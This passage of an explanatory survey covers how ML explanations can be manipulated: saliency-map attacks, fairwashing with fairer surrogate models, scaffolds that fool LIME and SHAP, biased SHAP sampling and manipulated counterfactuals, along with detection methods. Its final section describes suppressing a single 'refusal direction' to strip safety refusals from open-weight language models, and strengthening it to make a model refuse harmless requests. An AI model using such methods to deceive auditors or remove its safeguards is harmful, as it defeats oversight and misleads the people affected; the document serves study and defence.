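The model's behaviour on the data can't reveal which attribute it "really" uses. The auditor could find out which formula the lender has installed by submitting a fictitious man who isn't in the club. But no such person appears in the data, so the lender can choose the model's output for him without reducing its accuracy. We can conclude from the data only that s and p together determine the decision.

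With Heo and colleagues' altered maps, by contrast, removing the parts of an image marked as unimportant damaged the prediction. The equivalent test on f = p would support its explanation, because setting s to zero and leaving p alone does not change the output.

In practice, a proxy rarely matches a sensitive attribute perfectly. If s and p differ for 2% of applicants, a lender that switches from one to the other to alter the explanation also changes 2% of its decisions. A difference in explanations also doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that changing how a model measures distances between data points can change its explanations even when its performance stays similar.

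### Smoothing and averaging the maps

Sharp corners make the gradient unstable, so Dombrowski and colleagues proposed rounding them off when calculating the explanation. They replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus, (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx)), where a smaller β gives a gentler bend. In the example of max(x₁, x₂), setting β to 1 gives gradients of about (0.502, 0.498) at one point and (0.498, 0.502) at the other, so the map barely changes between them.

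On manipulated images, lowering β recovered the original map for all six explanation methods. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could still target it, but with much less success. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but required 10 to 50 times as many calculations. It also made manipulating the weights more damaging to accuracy. Heo and colleagues' model lost about ten percentage points of top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false.

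Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, object that smoothing explains a different network from the one that made the prediction. They instead average the maps from several methods, assuming that an image altered to fool one method won't fool the others in the same way. They tested an attacker who knew which methods went into the average and altered the image to fool all of them together. Averaging weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The correlation with the attacker's chosen map rose by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 when the attack targeted a single method. The test also assumed that the attacker couldn't change the network, so it doesn't cover a dishonest developer.

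### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Anders and colleagues' defence removes the part of the gradient that the data don't determine. In the lender's two-input example, real applicants lie on the line where s = p. Projecting either gradient, (1, 0) or (0, 1), onto that line gives (0.5, 0.5). In the bank's example, the projected weights are about 0.90 on sex, 0.09 on income and 0.03 on tax, both before and after the manipulation.

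A projected explanation no longer depends on which formula the lender chose, so it can't establish what the lender intended. If the auditor added s to the analysis, a lender who had never recorded anyone's sex and used p in good faith would get the same result as one who used s and hid it. That may still suit an auditor who cares about the effect on women.

The projection also requires a good estimate of the manifold. For simple images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 was too varied for this, so they trained another neural network to learn the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe larger datasets such as ImageNet as resource-intensive and challenging. The projected maps of the original and manipulated models looked very similar. Even when the attacker trained a model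 specifically to fool the projection, its projected maps were considerably harder to control than ordinary ones. An auditor who uses the lender's data to estimate the manifold would have to trust that the data are genuine.

### Training models to have stable explanations

Developers can also build models whose explanations are more stable. Baniecki and Biecek describe a method by Chen and colleagues that penalises a network during training if small changes to an input alter its Integrated Gradients map. More recent methods can certify that no misleading explanation exists within a specified range of inputs or weights. In adversarial training, a model learns from deliberately altered inputs. Noppel's 2026 dissertation extends this technique to cover attacks on explanations and compares the result with earlier ways of stabilising explanations.

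Noppel's defence addresses manipulation of the inputs to a finished model. It could help a hospital if the model's developer wants accurate maps but someone might have tampered with the scans. It offers much less protection against a lender that trains its own model and wants misleading maps, because that lender would have no reason to use it. None of the defences that Baniecki and Biecek surveyed clearly addressed back doors either.

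## Fairwashing with a fairer stand-in model

The attacks on saliency maps required altering the model or its inputs, but a lender can look fairer than it is without doing either. It can keep using an unfair model and give the auditor a surrogate that mostly agrees with that model but treats men and women more equally.

Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the word "fairwashing" in 2019 for this kind of deception. They argue that dishonest companies can exploit legal rules that require explanations without specifying what makes one valid. Other researchers have since widened the term. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) uses it for manipulated fairness audits in general, and *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) applies it to a platform that changes some of the answers it gives auditors. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) extends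 it to language models and finds that models closer to being fair are easier to fairwash. Researchers have still measured the original version, which uses a surrogate model, most thoroughly.

### How LaundryML finds a fairer surrogate

Aïvodji and colleagues wrote an algorithm, LaundryML, that explains a model with a rule list. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a reader checks in order, stopping at the first that applies. An example is "if income is at least £40,000, approve; otherwise, if debt is over £5,000, refuse; otherwise, approve."

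LaundryML gives each possible list a score, where lower is better:

score = (1 − β) × disagreement + β × gap + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is 1 − fidelity, and the gap is the list's own demographic parity gap. The company chooses β, which sets how much fairness matters relative to fidelity, and λ, which penalizes longer lists. Suppose two lists have three rules each and λ is 0.005. The first disagrees with the model on 5% of people and has a gap of 0.16. The second disagrees on 10% and has a gap of 0.02. The list with the lower score wins. When β is 0.1, they score 0.076 and 0.107, so the more faithful list wins. When β is 0.5, they score 0.120 and 0.075, so the fairer-looking list wins.

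An existing program called CORELS finds the list with the best score, skipping groups of lists that it can prove are worse. LaundryML then produces alternatives by banning each condition in the best list in turn, such as "income is at least £40,000", and searching again. It puts the results in a queue ordered by score and repeats the process with the list at the front. The company can then pick the alternative that suits it.

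### Answering a group, and answering one person

Aïvodji and colleagues imagined a group of people who complain together and demand one explanation for all the decisions made about them. They trained a random forest on each of two datasets, Adult Income and COMPAS, and drew the complainants from other people in the same dataset. For each dataset, they produced 50 lists with each of 12 combinations of β and λ. They then chose the list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the model's gap.

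| Dataset | Groups compared | Model's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| COMPAS | Racial groups | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

FairML, an auditing tool that ranks attributes by their influence, placed sex second in the Adult Income model but last in the surrogate. On COMPAS, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

The COMPAS surrogate is a poor explanation because it disagrees with the model for one person in four. The Adult Income surrogate does better, but its score of 0.908 is less impressive because most people in that dataset have low incomes. A surrogate that predicted a low income for everyone would probably agree with the model at least three-quarters of the time, and its gap would be zero.

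Fairwashing is easier when a company has to answer only one person's complaint. LaundryML then needs a rule list that gives this person the same answer as the model and looks fair among similar people, which Aïvodji and colleagues defined as the nearest 10% of the group. They tested 2,634 women in Adult Income and 285 Black defendants in COMPAS. All had received the unfavourable answer, and the model's gap among people similar to them was above 0.05. On COMPAS, they found a matching list for everyone at every setting of β. On Adult Income, the share with a matching list rose from 92.9% when β was 0.1 to 100% when it was 0.9. At that highest setting, they could give every woman a list with no gap and every defendant a list with at most half the model's gap.

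These success rates are high partly because the test is easy to pass. A rule that refused everyone in the neighbourhood would match the complainant's refusal and have a gap of zero. The complainant can't easily challenge such a rule, because she knows only the decision in her own case.

### How high fidelity can hide a gap

The surrogate in the earlier example hid a gap by making all its errors in one group, but a surrogate can also hide a gap with errors in both. In the table, the lender's model again approves 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women. All three surrogates have a fidelity of 0.90, so each differs from the model on ten of the 100 people.

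| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Fidelity for men | Fidelity for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 30 | 20 | 0.20 | | |
| Surrogate with evenly spread errors | 29 | 21 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Surrogate that approves ten refused women | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Surrogate that refuses five approved men and approves five refused women | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last surrogate hides the whole gap even though its fidelity is the same for both groups, because its errors go against men and in favour of women. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the general rule. If each wrongful approval counts as +1 and each wrongful refusal as −1, the difference between the two groups' averages equals the difference between the surrogate's gap and the model's. Here the averages are −0.10 for men and +0.10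 for women, so the gap falls by 0.20.

With two groups of equal size, a surrogate can therefore change the gap by up to 2 × (1 − fidelity). A fidelity of 0.908 would allow a change of about 0.18, and the Adult Income surrogate needed a change of only 0.07. If the groups differ in size, errors in the smaller one change the gap even more.

The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a short rule list can make its errors in the right places, but LaundryML can find lists that do because many different simple models fit the same decisions about equally well. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows that deliberately searching such a set of equally accurate models finds a much fairer one than picking at random. An honest company could use this search to find and deploy a fairer model. A company that fairwashes uses the same kind of search but keeps making decisions with the unfair model.

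### Leaving race and sex out of the explanation

A surrogate can also mislead people without changing the gap much. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a bail model that relied on race and gender and ignored whether defendants had previously been in jail or missed court dates. They then wrote surrogates with different combinations of these features. They showed each of 41 law students either the model or one surrogate and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

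| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row has only about ten students, so one answer changes a rate by about ten percentage points, but that can't explain the difference between 10% and 70%. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

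These surrogates could leave out race because other features in the data carried much the same information. With groups of equal size and a fidelity of 98.2%, the gap in release rates between races differs by less than 0.04 between the surrogate and the model, so a student who compared the surrogate's release rates by race would have seen nearly the same inequality. When six other students could ask for separate explanations for each race and gender, only one of them trusted the model.

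A surrogate can also include a sensitive attribute where few readers will notice it. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) found that a company can push the question that reveals discrimination further down a surrogate decision tree. They had assumed it would be among the first few questions. Moving it down is easier if the model discriminates against only some members of the disadvantaged group, which they consider the more realistic case.

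### New complainants and new models

The company builds its surrogate for a particular set of complainants, so an auditor might expect it to fail on anyone else. In early experiments with LaundryML, fidelity was slightly lower for new people, which gave this idea some support. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four datasets, four kinds of model, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of fairness. They replaced LaundryML's combined score with a fixed limit on unfairness and found the most faithful surrogate within that limit, then repeated this for 300 limits.

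Logistic regression surrogates with at most half the model's unfairness had a fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on a dataset of bank marketing calls, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on a dataset of credit card defaults. This was only slightly below the fidelity of surrogates built without any limit on unfairness. (The credit card result proves little, because the models' demographic parity gaps on that dataset were only 0.02 to 0.03 to begin with.)

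The fairwashed surrogates performed about as well on people the company had never seen as on the complainants, so a second group of complainants would expose only a minority of them. This is because building a fairwashed surrogate is the same task as training a fair classifier, with the model's decisions as the labels. Methods that help fair classifiers work on new people also help fairwashed surrogates do so.

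Companies also update their models, which might make an old surrogate inconsistent with new decisions. To test this, the 2021 study built surrogates for one model and compared them with three other models trained on the same data. One surrogate of a neural network on Adult Income had a fidelity of 95% to that network and 93% to 95% to the other models. But this surrogate had to be only slightly fairer than the network, because the limit on unfairness was 0.05 and the network's unfairness was about 0.06 by the same measure. Some surrogates in the study did not transfer to the other models.

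Aïvodji and colleagues concluded that neither high fidelity nor a small change in fidelity rules out fairwashing. They proposed finding the lowest unfairness that any surrogate can achieve at a given fidelity. If even the fairest surrogate is nearly as unfair as the model, fairwashing can't work. The range of achievable unfairness was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, and they had also found Adult Income easier to fairwash. This method measures how much fairwashing is possible, but it can't show whether a company has done it. To detect fairwashing, they suggested looking for specific groups on which the surrogate has low fidelity.

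### Comparing errors between groups

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, developed the first method for detecting this kind of fairwashing. They began with a proof that explains why an auditor can't simply accuse every company whose surrogate looks fairer than its model. Let T be the share of people approved by the model whom the surrogate also approves, and F the share of people refused by the model whom the surrogate approves. If T and F are the same for both groups, then

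surrogate's gap = model's gap × (T − F)

A perfect surrogate has T = 1 and F = 0, so it reproduces the whole gap. The surrogate with evenly spread errors has T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, so its gap is 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16, a fifth smaller than the model's, even though nobody designed it to look fairer. When errors are evenly spread, this kind of fairwashing is unavoidable if the model is unfair and the surrogate is imperfect. Errors that differ between the groups can shrink the gap further or enlarge it, but in the experiments, surrogates that weren't designed to hide unfairness still usually looked fairer than the model.

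The same formula shows how to recognise a deliberate attempt. If T and F stay equal across the groups, the surrogate's gap can reach zero only if T equals F, and then its answers have nothing to do with the model's. A company that wants a faithful surrogate with no gap must therefore let the rates differ between men and women, as they do in the last two rows here:

| Surrogate | T for men | T for women | F for men | F for women |
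|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Approves ten refused women | 100% | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Refuses five approved men, approves five refused women | 83% | 100% | 0% | 17% |

The method, FRAUD-Detect, calculates these rates and their complements for each group. It compares the groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of proportions differ and is zero when they match. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, FRAUD-Detect reports fairwashing.

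This is compatible with the pessimistic results of 2021. Those experiments looked for changes in overall fidelity, which a company can keep high. FRAUD-Detect instead compares errors between groups, and the company has to manipulate that difference to shrink the gap. It is still difficult to tell deliberate differences from accidental ones. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that some divergence between groups is inevitable with an imperfect surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues measured this divergence in unmanipulated surrogates. Average fidelity differed between groups by 0.1 to 7.4 percentage points, and in the worst case one group's fidelity was 13.5 points below the overall average.

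### How well the detector works

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on COMPAS, Adult Income and the bank marketing data. The divergence generally rose as they made the fairwashing stronger. When decision trees explained a random forest on COMPAS, halving the surrogate's gap raised the divergence fourfold. The signal was much weaker on the bank marketing data. When trees explained an AdaBoost model (a combination of many simple classifiers), the average divergence was 0.035 at the level they call 5% fairwashing and 0.034 at 50%.

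They also considered a company that knows about the detector and looks for the fairest surrogate that stays below the threshold. The target was an AdaBoost model on COMPAS with a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present a surrogate with no gap and escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, it could only reduce the gap to 0.107.

Shamsabadi and colleagues see this as evidence that the detector is robust, since evading it leaves a gap of more than 10%. But a gap of 0.107 is half the true gap, a reduction that would have counted as a success for LaundryML. An auditor using the stricter threshold could also accuse companies that have done almost nothing wrong, because similar surrogates of AdaBoost models had an average divergence of 0.101 at only 5% fairwashing. An auditor who wants few false accusations will have to let moderate fairwashing pass.

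### What the auditor needs to see

FRAUD-Detect needs only the surrogate from the lender and doesn't require access to the lender's model. The auditor runs the surrogate on each complainant's data, and also needs to know their group and the decision they received. The complainants supply these decisions themselves, so the lender can't replace them with better-looking ones.

An auditor with this information can also calculate the model's gap directly by counting the lender's approvals, which went to 30 of the 50 men and 20 of the 50 women, so she has no reason to use the surrogate's gap as a measure of the model's. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence about whether the lender's explanation was misleading.

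Both calculations depend on who complains. The experiments used random samples of each dataset as complainants, but real complainants are likely to be people the lender refused. If the lender refused all of them, the gap among them is zero however unfair the model is, and the auditor can't calculate T because the model approved none of them. She would have to find approved applicants willing to share their data, or get the decisions from the lender and trust that they are genuine.

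Comparing groups also doesn't help a single complainant, who has no one else's decisions to compare with her own. It wouldn't detect a surrogate like Lakkaraju and Bastani's either, which leaves out race but matches nearly every decision. If the match is perfect, T is 1 and F is 0 for both groups, so the divergence is zero. The auditor would still see the full gap between the groups in the surrogate's decisions if she calculated it instead of checking whether the rules mention race.

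## Making LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals hide bias

An auditor who distrusts a lender's explanations can produce her own by running standard software on the lender's model, since LIME, SHAP and some counterfactual methods need only black-box access. But the lender still supplies the model, and often the data, and can design either one so that unmodified software produces misleading explanations.

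### A model that recognises the explainer's inputs

LIME and SHAP explain a model's predictions by querying it with synthetic records. LIME adds random noise to each feature of an applicant's record, which can produce an applicant with −0.4 years in a job. SHAP keeps some of the applicant's features and takes the others from a background record, which can produce a 22-year-old with 24 years of service. Neither method accounts for how features are correlated in real people, so many of the synthetic records lie off the data manifold and are easy to recognise as synthetic.

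Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a company can exploit this. They surround a biased rule f with what they call a scaffold, which consists of a harmless rule ψ and a detector that judges whether an input is real:

model's answer = f(x) if x looks real, ψ(x) if x looks artificial

The detector was a random forest trained to tell real records from artificial copies made the way LIME or SHAP would make them.

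Suppose f approves men and refuses women, while ψ approves anyone who applied online. Real applicants get their decisions from f. But LIME fits its linear model to decisions about artificial copies of an applicant, and nearly all of those decisions come from ψ. LIME therefore reports that only applying online matters, which is true of nearly all the inputs it tested.

In the experiments, f used only the sensitive attribute. On COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities, ψ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, ψ used the size of loan repayments relative to income. The table shows how often the attack kept the sensitive attribute from ranking first in the explanation.

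| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | LIME | SHAP | Agreement with f in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME agreed with the biased model f on every real record, so the company could hide the bias without changing any of its decisions. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's weight on race went from −0.42 to 0, and the made-up feature got a weight of 0.42.

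Fooling SHAP changed some of the real decisions. The model can disagree with f only when the detector misclassifies a real record as artificial and passes it to ψ. If ψ agrees with f half the time by chance, 25% disagreement means the detector misclassified about half of the real communities. A company that used this model would discriminate less consistently than it intended.

SHAP was also harder to fool when ψ combined two made-up features. The attack then moved race out of first place in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, so when no single feature explains the prediction, SHAP spreads the credit over several, and race can still rank first.

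Popoola and Sheppard (2026) overstate this attack's results for SHAP in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. They write that the attack comprehensively deceived both methods, with little loss of accuracy, in tests on income and recidivism, but none of the original tests predicted income.

### How good the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues repeated the COMPAS attack with detectors of varying quality, measured by F1 score. LIME continued to identify race until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.8, and above that it was very easy to fool. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the experiment and found almost the same pattern.

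Adjusting the usual settings doesn't protect the auditor from the attack. Changing the size of the neighbourhood LIME uses made no difference, nor did summarising SHAP's background data as 5 or 15 typical records instead of the 10 that the attacker expected.

Running both LIME and SHAP is more promising, because models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, though models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. But a disagreement between the two doesn't prove that anyone cheated. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four explanation methods to an ordinary neural network's diabetes prediction for one patient and got four conflicting explanations.

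### Making the artificial inputs more realistic

If the artificial inputs resembled real records closely enough, the detector would fail. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) takes this approach with LIME, whose standard version adds the same kind of random noise to every feature. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) replaces the noise with generators that learn to imitate the training data. (The title refers to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted.)

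Baniecki and Biecek describe several similar defences. One draws SHAP's replacement values from records close to the applicant's. Another uses "knockoffs", synthetic features that preserve the correlations in the real data. A third discards abnormal inputs before calculating the explanation.

The detector results suggest that these inputs don't need to be perfect, since LIME still identified race when the detector was moderately accurate. But an attacker who knows which generator the auditor uses can train a new detector on its output, so a defence that defeats only the old detector may not last. The auditor also needs genuine data to build the generator, so the dieselgate paper recommends legally requiring access to training data for sensitive models.

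*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) keeps the artificial inputs and detects attacks by using nearest neighbours to find model answers that are abnormal for their inputs. It then tries to repair the explanation. This reduced the effect of scaffolding on several datasets, and SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's artificial inputs are more realistic. The defence needs realistic samples and extra queries, which can be expensive. The tests didn't include a company that cheats only occasionally, which is harder to detect.

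Chauhan and colleagues propose SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, SHLIME still identified race reliably against detectors with F1 scores up to about 0.75. Above that, its reliability declined more gradually than LIME's. However, they tested it only against detectors designed for LIME or SHAP, and acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector designed for SHLIME.

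Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores also fails when an attack reduces LIME's score for race to zero, as it did for the defendant above, because the product is then zero whatever the SHAP score is. Multiplying them loses the direction of the effect too, because two negative scores give a positive product. The paper says SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, like the −20 for income in the lender's SHAP table.

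### Testing explanations on real applicants

Rawal and colleagues' test, AXE, uses no artificial inputs. AXE scores an explanation by how well the features that explanation ranks highest predict the model's decisions. For each applicant, it finds the real applicants who are most similar on those features alone and uses the model's decisions about them to guess its decision about that applicant. The score is the share of correct guesses.

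Suppose half of the applicants are men, and the lender approves every man and refuses every woman. If an explanation names sex as the most important feature, AXE compares each man with other men, all of whom the lender approved, and gives the explanation a score of 1.0. If the explanation names applying online instead, AXE compares a man who applied online with other online applicants. About half of them are women, whom the lender refused, so the score is around 0.5. The scaffold can't interfere because AXE uses only decisions about real people.

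Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 attack in ten versions, using the same three datasets. In all ten, the true explanation, which named the sensitive attribute, scored higher on AXE (0.955 to 1.000) than the false one, which named the decoy (0.680 to 0.765). On German Credit, where 69% of applicants are men, the false explanations scored 0.68 and 0.69, about what an auditor would get by always guessing the more common decision.

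Two older tests did much worse: one failed in three of the ten cases and the other in seven. Both alter the features that an explanation ranks as important or unimportant and measure how much the model's output changes. The altered records are artificial, so they can trigger the scaffold just as LIME's do. Even without an attack, these tests tend to favour explanation methods that work the same way as the tests.

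Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, report the same ten results as a 100% success rate and call AXE invulnerable to the attack. That is reasonable for this attack, but the test was easy. Each biased rule used a single attribute, and the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand. With such a rule, an auditor would find an enormous gap by counting approvals, without using AXE.

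They also didn't test an attacker who knew about AXE. That attacker would gain nothing by changing the model's answers to artificial inputs, but could choose a better decoy. If the decoy matched sex for 98% of applicants, the false explanation would score about 0.98 and the true one 1.00. A perfect proxy, such as the club membership in the earlier example, would score the same as sex.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation method limited to querying a model can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. Their proof relies on a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on all other inputs. Such a model must tell the two apart, which it can't do if the auditor queries it with ordinary applicants' records. Their conclusion may still hold because of perfect proxies like the club membership.

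The survey is also inconsistent about earlier evidence for this limit. It first says Anders and colleagues proved that no such method can reliably separate fair models from unfair ones, then says they only constructed particular attacks. Their proof is general, but it covers only gradient-based explanations.

### Choosing the people SHAP compares

A company can mislead SHAP without changing its model. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022), Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues consider an auditor who already knows that a model favours men. The company replies that the model doesn't use sex directly and that men score better on legitimate criteria. In their example, employers filling a job that involves carrying heavy objects selected for height and muscle mass, and hired 73% of the men and 11% of the women.

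To check the company's claim, the auditor uses SHAP to score how much each feature contributes to the gap between the groups. She compares a sample of women with a background sample of men. The scores add up to the difference between the two samples' average outcomes, so a large score for sex suggests that the model uses it directly. For privacy reasons, the company gives her only a few hundred complete records, which it chooses itself.

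Suppose a lender adds 20 points to a man's score if he has been in his job for at least five years. Women get no bonus. Half of the men and half of the women have worked that long. Dividing the bonus by Shapley values gives these average scores for sex among the women:

| Men in the background sample | SHAP score for sex |
|---|---|
| All with at least five years' service | −15 |
| A random half-and-half mix | −10 |
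| All with less than five years' service | −5 |

The lender halves the apparent effect of sex by sending only men with short service. It can choose ones with high incomes so that their scores match those of men in general. The total gap then stays the same, but SHAP attributes more of it to income. This wouldn't work if the model gave every man the same bonus, because each man in the background data would then produce the same SHAP value for sex.

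Laberge and colleagues automate the choice by giving each man a weight ωⱼ, which is the probability of drawing him for the sample. They choose the weights that minimise

β × (ω₁φ₁ + … + ωₙφₙ) + λ × W

Here φⱼ is the average SHAP score for sex when man j is the comparison, and β is 1 or −1, whichever makes the first term initially positive. W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs for the weighted men and for all men, which measures how far the outputs would have to move for the two distributions to match. A larger λ makes the sample look more representative but hides less of the bias.

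The auditor has the model's outputs for everyone, so she can check whether the sample is representative. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of outputs, and a Wald test compares the averages. The company knows about both tests, so for each value of λ, it draws 100 samples and counts how many the tests would flag. It then uses the weights that hide the most bias among those flagged less than 10% of the time.

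In 46 attacks using samples of 200 records, the method typically reduced the sensitive attribute's score by about 90% on COMPAS and the bank marketing dataset, and by about 50% on Adult Income and Communities and Crime. The auditor's tests consistently failed to expose the fraud. They wrongly flagged no more than 5% of honest samples, as intended.

An earlier attack by Baniecki and Biecek altered the background records with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. Laberge and colleagues found that this attack reduced the score on Adult Income by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours. On the bank marketing and Communities and Crime data, the auditor's tests soon detected it. The algorithm can also create records of unrealistic people, which an attacker can avoid by choosing among real records.

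The new method works less well when the company wants to hide several related attributes. In early tests on Adult Income, it greatly reduced the scores of two of three attributes linked to sex, but the third stayed about the same or grew slightly. The method also works only on versions of SHAP that ignore correlations between features, though these include most methods in the standard SHAP software.

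The simplest defence is for the auditor to draw the sample herself, for example by choosing 200 row numbers at random and asking for those records. In the paper's scenario, the company first tries a random sample and finds that it reveals the bias. If the auditor can't choose the sample, she could compare both its features and its outputs with those of the full dataset. In the lender's case, the lack of men with long service would stand out. A random draw doesn't help if the company has falsified the whole dataset.

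### Counterfactuals that look equally demanding

Auditors also use counterfactuals to look for discrimination. If refused women have to change much more than refused men to get a loan, the model may be unfair even if it refuses women and men at the same rate. The change from the original record to the counterfactual is called recourse, and its difficulty is usually measured as the distance between the two.

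Many methods search for a counterfactual x′ by trying to minimise

λ × (f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model is likely to approve x′, and the second is small when x′ is close to the applicant's record x. The search starts at x and moves in small steps that reduce the total. It stops when no small step reduces the total further, even if a much closer counterfactual exists in another direction.

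Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to exploit this. In their example, a man and a woman are refused loans, and the search finds similar changes that would get each of them approved. But when the company changes the man's age by half a year and runs the search again, the search finds a much easier way for him to get approved. The auditor, who uses the original records, sees no difference between the sexes.

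Training has two stages. The first finds a small change, δ, and a network that would approve refused men if the company added δ to their records. The second adjusts the network so that counterfactual explanations suggest equally large changes for men and women with ordinary records, but still suggest small changes for men with δ added. In both stages, the network also learns to predict the correct outcomes.

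On the Communities and Crime dataset, the network predicted whether a community had a low risk of violent crime. The disadvantaged group was majority-Black communities. The table shows the average size of the change needed to get a favourable prediction under four search methods. Prototype search steers towards typical approved records, and DiCE produces several varied counterfactuals.

| Search method | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities with δ added |
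|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| Wachter's method, changing few features | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Prototype search | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

The change made the adjustments needed for recourse about 20 times smaller with Wachter's method and two to five times smaller with the others. The disguise was less convincing for DiCE because a gap of 7 remained between the groups. On German Credit, the paper reports that the adjustments shrank by about half, though some of its figures for that dataset are inconsistent.

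The manipulation also reduced the network's accuracy on Communities and Crime, from 81.2% to 77.9% in the worst case. The change δ wasn't always tiny. For two methods on German Credit, it added up to more than two standard deviations across the seven features the search could alter. An auditor who compared the original records with the ones the company used might notice that.

### Finding the cheaper recourse

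Slack and colleagues tried three defences on the Communities and Crime dataset, mainly with Wachter's method. For two of them, a weaker search and smaller models, they trained new manipulated networks, so those tests included an attacker who adapts to the defence.

- **Starting the search elsewhere.** When the search started from a randomly altered version of the record, δ made recourse only 1.2 times cheaper. The manipulated network's accuracy was also lower, at 75.3%. Starting from the average approved record barely helped, since recourse was still 16.9 times cheaper.
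- **Searching fewer features.** As they reduced the number of features the search could change from 99 towards 59, the attacker could no longer create the cheap recourse. Accuracy hardly changed.
- **Using a smaller network.** With a quarter of the parameters, the attack was much weaker, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%.

An auditor can choose where to start her search without the company's cooperation, but she can't choose the size of the company's model. She could also run several searches from nearby points and keep the result that requires the smallest change, which would make her less likely to miss a hidden option. Slack and colleagues call for methods guaranteed to find the best counterfactual, since the deception depends on a search that stops too early.

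The attack assumes that the company knows which search method the auditor will use. The auditor could keep the method secret, but Slack and colleagues point out that regulators often publish their tests so that companies know how to comply. The researchers leave open whether a network trained to fool one method would also fool another.

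## Explanations of large language models

A large language model has billions of parameters and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers explain these models by finding meaningful directions in their activations. Users usually rely on what the model writes about its own reasoning. Both kinds of explanation can help an attacker or mislead the people who rely on them.

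### The direction that controls refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that this behaviour depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. When the researchers suppressed that direction, the models rarely refused harmful requests and otherwise worked much as before. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

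The finding held for 13 open-weight models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Anyone can download and alter open-weight models, but customers who reach a model only through a company's website can't suppress the direction, because that takes white-box access to the model's internals.

Several teams had already shown that people with white-box access could remove a model's refusals by training it further. The discovery made this easier, because attackers no longer needed that training or examples of harmful answers.

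The effect also varied between models. The altered Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of 159 harmful test requests with its standard system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%, while for Qwen 7B the system prompt made little difference. Even for the Llama-2 models, the system prompt offers little protection, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can delete the prompt.

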